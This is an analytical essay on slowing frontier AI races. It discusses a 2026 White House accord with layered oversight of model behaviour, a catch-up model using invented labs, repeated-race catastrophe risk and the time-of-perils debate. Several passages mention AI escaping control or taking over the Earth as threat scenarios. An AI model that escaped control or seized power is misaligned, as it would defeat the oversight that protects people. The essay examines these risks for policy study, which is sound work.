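Quite a few people in the industry support pacing AI development, at least in public. Parrack lists Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the leaders who called for it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Most Americans might welcome such an agreement. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow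 AI?*, cites a poll from early October in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

However, a company can support pacing in general without giving anything up. Parrack recounts that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, but those were responses to its own safety failures. Parrack uses these delays to argue that a steadier pace might not slow the United States down at all. That may be true for companies that keep having accidents, but a company that avoided them would still have to give up some speed.

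Amodei argues that staying in front lets Anthropic pull the industry harder towards better safety practices, although he grants that it could do so to some extent from behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this extra influence is worth speeding up the whole industry, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He agrees with Amodei that worries about China don't rule out slowing down. He argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls for this purpose.

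President Trump has shown little interest in slowing AI development. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal to cooperate, even though a summit with Xi Jinping had just made some progress. The two governments had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks a Democratic Congress might pass an AI law from January 2027, possibly against the White House's wishes.

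### What did the companies actually sign?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the companies signed on September 29, 2026, is two pages long and voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that a frontier company should set up:

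1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. None of this limits their speed, so the accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the message as encouragement for the companies to press ahead. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that each company can decide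 the extent of its own oversight.

The accord could still be a start. Auditors who can check a company's safety controls could later check a speed limit, and the companies could discuss one at their regular meetings. But the members are a small part of the field. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Thinking Machines or Microsoft.

Smaller companies had already complained about an earlier arrangement, a voluntary framework that the White House agreed on in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. It lets the government review a new model for up to 30 days before release. The government did not publish the framework. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining either condition, and seems to leave out open-weight models.

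Nolan found disagreement about whom this omission would help. Companies trying to catch up face fewer obstacles if the review doesn't apply to them. But some open-weight developers feared that customers would prefer models with government approval, which they had no clear way to get. A follower might develop its model faster because of the exemption and then have trouble selling it to banks and hospitals. The exemption matters more than the sales problem for whether a settled race stays settled, because it covers the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that come closest to the frontier.

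### How long could the leaders slow down before a follower drew level?

Whether today's leaders can close the race depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible. To support this, they divide Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and training environments bought from American suppliers. If the leaders slow down, home-grown progress continues at its old speed, but much of the derived progress slows too.

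Let the leader advance 1 point a month at full speed. Let $h$ be the follower's home-grown progress in points a month, and $d$ the progress it derives from a leader at full speed. If the leader slows to a fraction $s$ of full speed, the follower advances $h + ds$ points a month. A gap of $G$ points then closes in

$$T = \frac{G}{h + ds - s}$$

months, provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive.

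Suppose Quill is 6 points behind Northgate, a lag of six months, and Northgate slows to half speed. The rates are invented.

| Quill's situation | $h$ | $d$ | Quill's progress per month | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All its progress is home-grown | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Half is home-grown, half derived | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Northgate also blocks most distillation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 60 |
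| Chip controls also slow Quill's own research | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | never |

In the first two rows, Quill keeps pace with Northgate when both are at full speed, so $h + d = 1$ and the formula simplifies to $T = G/(h(1-s))$. Over that time, Northgate falls $T(1-s) = G/h$ months behind its full-speed schedule. In the second row, Quill gets half its progress from Northgate, so Northgate can fall $6/0.5 = 12$ months behind schedule, twice the lag, before Quill catches up. Northgate reaches that limit after 12 months if it stops completely, 24 months at half speed, and 48 months at three-quarters speed.

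Northgate would probably speed up again well before Quill caught up. If it wanted to keep a lead of 2 points, it could delay for only 8 months. That is less than the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain, and much less than the two years at the top of Amodei's range.

The derived part also doesn't slow down immediately, because Quill can keep learning from models Northgate has already released. If it kept deriving progress at the old rate for the first six months, the gap in the second row would close in 18 months instead of 24. But Quill has less to learn from Northgate as the gap narrows, so the last few points might take longer than the formula implies.

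Smuggled chips don't fit the scheme very well. They come from the United States, so tilmanr and Schaeffer count them as derived, but Nvidia wouldn't make fewer chips if Anthropic trained its models more slowly. Unless someone also stops the smuggling, that part of Quill's progress belongs in $h$.

Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress comes from learning from the leaders, but Parrack's estimate allows a rough guess. If a leading Chinese laboratory does research at 53% of the American speed (1/1.9) but has stayed about the same number of months behind, something else must supply the remaining 47%. Learning from the leaders is the obvious candidate. But the guess relies on a 3.5-fold difference in compute, which is only an estimate for recent years, and Chinese researchers may be using their chips better.

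Others disagree about how large the derived part is. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, concludes that pacing in the United States would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too. It draws on a rough breakdown of Kimi K3's capabilities by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, but notes that Leech's confidence in the numbers is unclear. It adds that American laboratories now use several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered, so a leader that slowed down would still benefit from its followers' work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* denies that losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers substantially. If that is right, $h$ is close to 1 and the total delay available to the leaders is not much longer than the current lag.

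tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. In the example, reducing $d$ from 0.5 to 0.2 makes the slowdown last 36 months longer. The same measure would also hold Quill back if Northgate never slowed down, so companies that are undecided about pacing have a reason to adopt it anyway.

### Which settlements are most exposed to newcomers?

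An agreement among today's leaders alone is the most vulnerable to new competitors, because each month of restraint makes entry more attractive to those who haven't signed. The accord's list of signatories could quickly go out of date, even within the United States. Nolan reports that four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left in August to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate scientific and engineering experiments. The company may never train a frontier model, but it has the people to try, and an agreement that binds six named companies would not cover it.

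A workable agreement would therefore have to apply to anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model. A compute threshold, like the one in the comparison with nuclear inspections, would have to fall by about 9% a month if efficiency triples each year, and by about 17% if it grows tenfold. If Congress revised the threshold every two years, it would be 9 or 100 times too high by the next revision. The AI Futures Project instead defines pacing by a level of capability, which doesn't need to be adjusted as efficiency improves, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

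A falling threshold also brings in more and smaller companies every year. They would have to pay for audits that Google can easily afford, and they would suspect, as some already do, that the rules were meant to protect incumbents. They might be partly right. Making the agreement cheap to join would address this complaint better than exempting small developers, because an exemption would leave the newcomers outside the agreement.

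A race that ends because rivals give up is less vulnerable to new competitors than one that ends by agreement, as long as the remaining leader keeps advancing. It needs no inspectors, but new investors can reopen it at any time. Discovery Loop raised its first funds from investors including Google's parent company, Alphabet, which will also supply its computing power for at least a year. An incumbent can therefore help create its own competitor, and whoever controls the chips has some influence over which former rivals return.

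A large lead in compute looks the hardest to overturn. Unlike a lead in research, it doesn't shrink when the leader trains more slowly, and Parrack's argument that the United States can pace itself depends on this. But the lead requires secure weights and working export controls, and it improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to be more cautious, rather than racing on because the lead feels fragile.

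Chip controls matter for all of these, and they are most useful for restraining newcomers that never signed anything. Nvidia's signature on the accord may matter more than intended, because a chipmaker could refuse large orders from developers that won't accept the common rules. Such refusals would restrain a start-up in California as easily as one in Singapore. They would restrain Chinese developers only for as long as those developers needed foreign chips, so an agreement without China would weaken as China's own chip production grew. If China joined, the agreement could rely on inspectors counting China's chips instead of on keeping chips out of the country, and better Chinese chips would no longer threaten it. But Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while maintaining export controls, and Beijing may not agree to restrain itself while the United States tries to preserve a twelvefold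 advantage.

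## What do repeated races do to total risk?

A settled race can reopen more than once, and the danger returns each time. If each race carries an independent chance $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of getting through $n$ races without one is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each race carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 95% after one race, 77% after five and 60% after ten. Keeping the total risk over ten races below 10% would require a risk of about 1% in each. In Gan's model, a common rule cuts the risk of a race from 75% to 6%, but ten races at 6% would still carry a 46% chance of catastrophe.

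### When one race changes the next

The formula assumes that every race is equally dangerous and that the outcomes are independent, but both assumptions are probably wrong. Developers may learn from each race, and defences may improve. Later races will also involve more capable systems, which may be harder to control and do more damage if control fails.

| Assumption | After 1 race | After 5 | After 10 |
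|---|---|---|---|
| Every race carries a 5% risk | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| Learning halves the risk each time | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Defences stop half of all catastrophes from the second race on | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| The risk grows by a fifth each time | 95% | 68% | 24% |
| Every race carries a 10% risk or none does, with even odds | 95% | 80% | 67% |

If learning halves the risk with each race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at about 90% even if the races never stop. Suppose learning is slower, so that the second race is half as risky as the first, the third is a third as risky as the first, and so on. The chance then falls to 86% after ten races and 69% after a thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero.

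The last row of the table shows one kind of dependence between races. Nobody knows whether racing to build AI is inherently dangerous, but the answer is the same for every race. The first race still carries an average risk of 5%, but each safe race now makes it less likely that racing is dangerous. After ten safe races, that probability has dropped from 50% to 26%, and the risk in the next race from 5% to 2.6%. Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies similar reasoning to whether superintelligence is possible. If it isn't, no number of attempts to build it will lead to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

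Dependence between races can also raise the total risk. If developers skip tests and nothing goes wrong, they may decide the tests were unnecessary and skip more next time.

### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan offered a hopeful view of how such dangers might end. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others perish. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. The philosopher Toby Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

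The time of perils hypothesis is that this risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a fairly short dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* calls it an important hypothesis among people concerned with existential risk. If it is true, the present generation could secure an enormous future by being careful for a while.

### Why high risk can make caution less valuable

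The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is high need this hypothesis more than they realise. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he later developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value $v$ and carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of this century and all later ones is then

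$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r},$$

counting a century only if humanity survives it. At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only $4v$. At 0.1%, it is $999v$.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, so the cut is worth $fv$, whatever the risk is. Halving a 20% risk prevents ten times as many catastrophes as halving a 2% risk, but each one prevented saves only a tenth as much, because at 20% a century something else will probably destroy humanity fairly soon. If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it worth less.

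The time of perils changes this calculation. Let there be $N$ dangerous periods, each with risk $r$, followed by a safe future worth $V$. Without any action, the chance of reaching safety is $(1-r)^N$. Cutting the risk in the current period from $r$ to $(1-f)r$ raises the chance of surviving that period by $fr$. Humanity must then survive the other $N-1$ periods, so the expected gain from the safe future is

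$$f \times r \times (1-r)^{N-1} \times V.$$

The cut also saves some value within the dangerous periods, but always less than $v$. At a 20% risk, the factor $(1-r)^{N-1}$ is 1 for a single dangerous period, 0.13 for ten and 0.014 for twenty.

Thorstad calculates the value of cutting the risk in the first dangerous century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the risk later falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life when there are two dangerous centuries, 2.8 when there are ten and 0.1 when there are fifty. If the risk falls only to 1%, the value with two dangerous centuries drops from 16 to 1.6. The cut is therefore worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the centuries after it are very safe.

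*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and a long life ahead if they survive. That person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. But if the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Higher risk can make caution more valuable or less. For a given $V$, the product $r(1-r)^{N-1}$ rises with $r$ until $r = 1/N$ and then falls. With one dangerous period, a higher risk always makes a proportional cut in that risk more valuable, but with ten periods this is true only up to a risk of 10% per period.

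### How new races lengthen the danger

Thorstad's formula uses centuries as its periods, but it works equally well if each period is one race. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk and a safety measure cuts it to 18%. If the race happens once, the measure raises the chance of reaching safety by 2 percentage points, from 80% to 82%. If newcomers reopen the race nine times, the chance of getting through all ten races without the measure is 10.7%, and applying it only to the first race adds less than 0.3 points.

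Repetition matters much less when the risk per race is lower. At 5% per race, $(1-r)^{N-1}$ is 0.63 for ten races, so a safety measure in the first race keeps nearly two-thirds of the value it would have if that race were the only one.

Repetition also changes which measures help most. If the cut from 20% to 18% applies to all ten races, it adds 3 points instead of 0.3. Preventing five of the ten races would add 22 points. Thorstad doubts that anyone today can lower risk across distant centuries, since few institutions last that long. But ten AI races might happen within a few decades, and an auditing system or a published safety method could plausibly last through all of them.

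### Could the danger end after one race?

If the first winner has a superintelligent AI, the AI or whoever controls it might be able to stop every later developer and manage other threats too. Nick Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2014. *High risk, low reward* explicitly leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so Thorstad's case against the time of perils doesn't cover the possibility that matters most for AI races.

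Rendall uses that possibility to argue against him. Drawing on Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rendall distinguishes risks that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes, from the risk of getting through a single change. The arrival of superintelligence may be such a change, in which case multiplying its risk over many centuries exaggerates the danger. But Rendall concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. To gain that advantage, Northgate, the invented leader, would have to permanently stop Quill and every later competitor in every country. A company or government with that much power would itself be dangerous if it were not benign.

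A lasting agreement might instead prevent new races without giving one winner so much power. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, with virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. For example, if all countries united into a single decision-maker, it would care about twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does, and only about six times as many as India or China does. Thorstad considers these increases far too small to reduce risk that much.

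This reply isn't decisive, because a twentyfold increase in the reason to act could produce a much larger or smaller fall in risk. In Gan's model, for instance, the labs slow down drastically once a common rule removes the contest between them. It is harder to predict how long such a rule would last. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, which is a long time for a treaty but only about half of one of Thorstad's centuries.

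Defences could also make late entrants harmless. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason in 2020 to expect that societies will eventually buy enough protection. In his model, the risk at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \delta\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta},$$

where $C_t$ is the output of consumer goods, $H_t$ is the output of the safety sector, and $\delta$, $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so an ideally run society moves workers and research into safety. The risk may rise for a while, but under a range of conditions it then falls towards zero.

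Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections. Most people who think existential risk is high blame new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases, rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord himself thinks that researching such systems would be a bad idea. Real societies also don't divide their resources ideally, because each country would rather let others pay for protection that benefits everyone, and an AI newcomer with $50 million has the same incentive.

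Learning between races would have a similar effect to better defences. Thorstad accepts that a steep enough fall in risk produces something like a time of perils. But he asks why risk should fall if technology causes it and is advancing rapidly.

Sagan thought that surviving civilisations would have to settle other planets. Doing so would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that settlers on Mars would be safe from an AI that had taken over the Earth.

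### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Thorstad's critics don't need to show that the danger will probably end soon. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future makes the expected stakes high. The formula shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present race is the only one and a 90% chance that there will be twenty, each with a risk of 20%. The expected value of $(1-r)^{N-1}$ is then

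$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.014 \approx 0.11,$$

which is about eight times as high as if twenty races were certain. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case of a single race.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) uses a similar calculation. If there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever make itself almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it first, preventing a catastrophe now is worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a hundredfold reduction hardly matters when some estimates of the number of future people reach $10^{52}$. One commenter objected that this defence seems to depend on a powerful technology that could eliminate all other risks, so people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject it.

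In his December 2025 reply, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad writes that the most valuable versions of the time of perils combine four claims: existential risk is now perhaps 10 to 20% per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million years or more without exception. Each claim needs evidence, and he doesn't think the combination deserves a 1% probability by default. He argues that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below $10^{-100}$.

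He adds that his opponents can't keep relying on small probabilities. Someone who gives a 1% chance each to the time of perils, a huge future population and the right moral theory has already divided the expected value by a million. Enough such concessions could remove even a very large advantage.

Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works, not trying to prove that 1% was the right number. He considers the time of perils far more credible than the carols. He also complains that Thorstad, in his published paper, calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, as if that were enough to dismiss the idea.

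Chappell is right that an inconclusive argument can still justify precautions, but Thorstad is also right that someone has to defend the probability. That probability matters much less for AI races, because avoiding a catastrophe that would kill most people now alive is worth a great deal even if $V$ covers only the next century. The number of races therefore matters even without assuming $10^{52}$ future people.

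### An old model in new hands, or a faster frontier

A newcomer can increase total risk without reopening a race. It may build or download a model that the leaders surpassed years ago, then misuse it or lose control of it. This risk depends on how many developers have the capability and how long it stays dangerous. Suppose 50 developers have such a model and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years, however slowly the leaders are moving.

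Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it will confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, more than the possibility of an AI escaping control. On this view, a careful first race doesn't end the danger, because a later developer's model might be perfectly obedient and help its owner make a weapon.

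Good defences can end the danger from an old model. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in common software, and the software's owners need 12 months to fix them. If followers get the same ability four to seven months later, the lag AISI found in cyber capabilities, criminals using the followers' models would have five to eight months to attack. If the repairs took only three months, those models would arrive too late to exploit the flaws. Defences against engineered diseases may take much longer to build, and each new level of capability could require new defences.

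Those defences may do nothing against the other danger, that a newcomer gets close enough to make the incumbents hurry. The catastrophe would then come from the incumbents' newest models, whose abilities nobody has yet prepared for, so it could happen even if the newcomer's own model were harmless. An agreement that included the newcomer might prevent this.

Slowing the frontier therefore has mixed effects on total risk. It gives developers more time to test each new model and delays the spread of the next dangerous capability. But defenders may also have to wait longer for models that could help them counter the dangerous capabilities already in circulation, which become cheaper every year.
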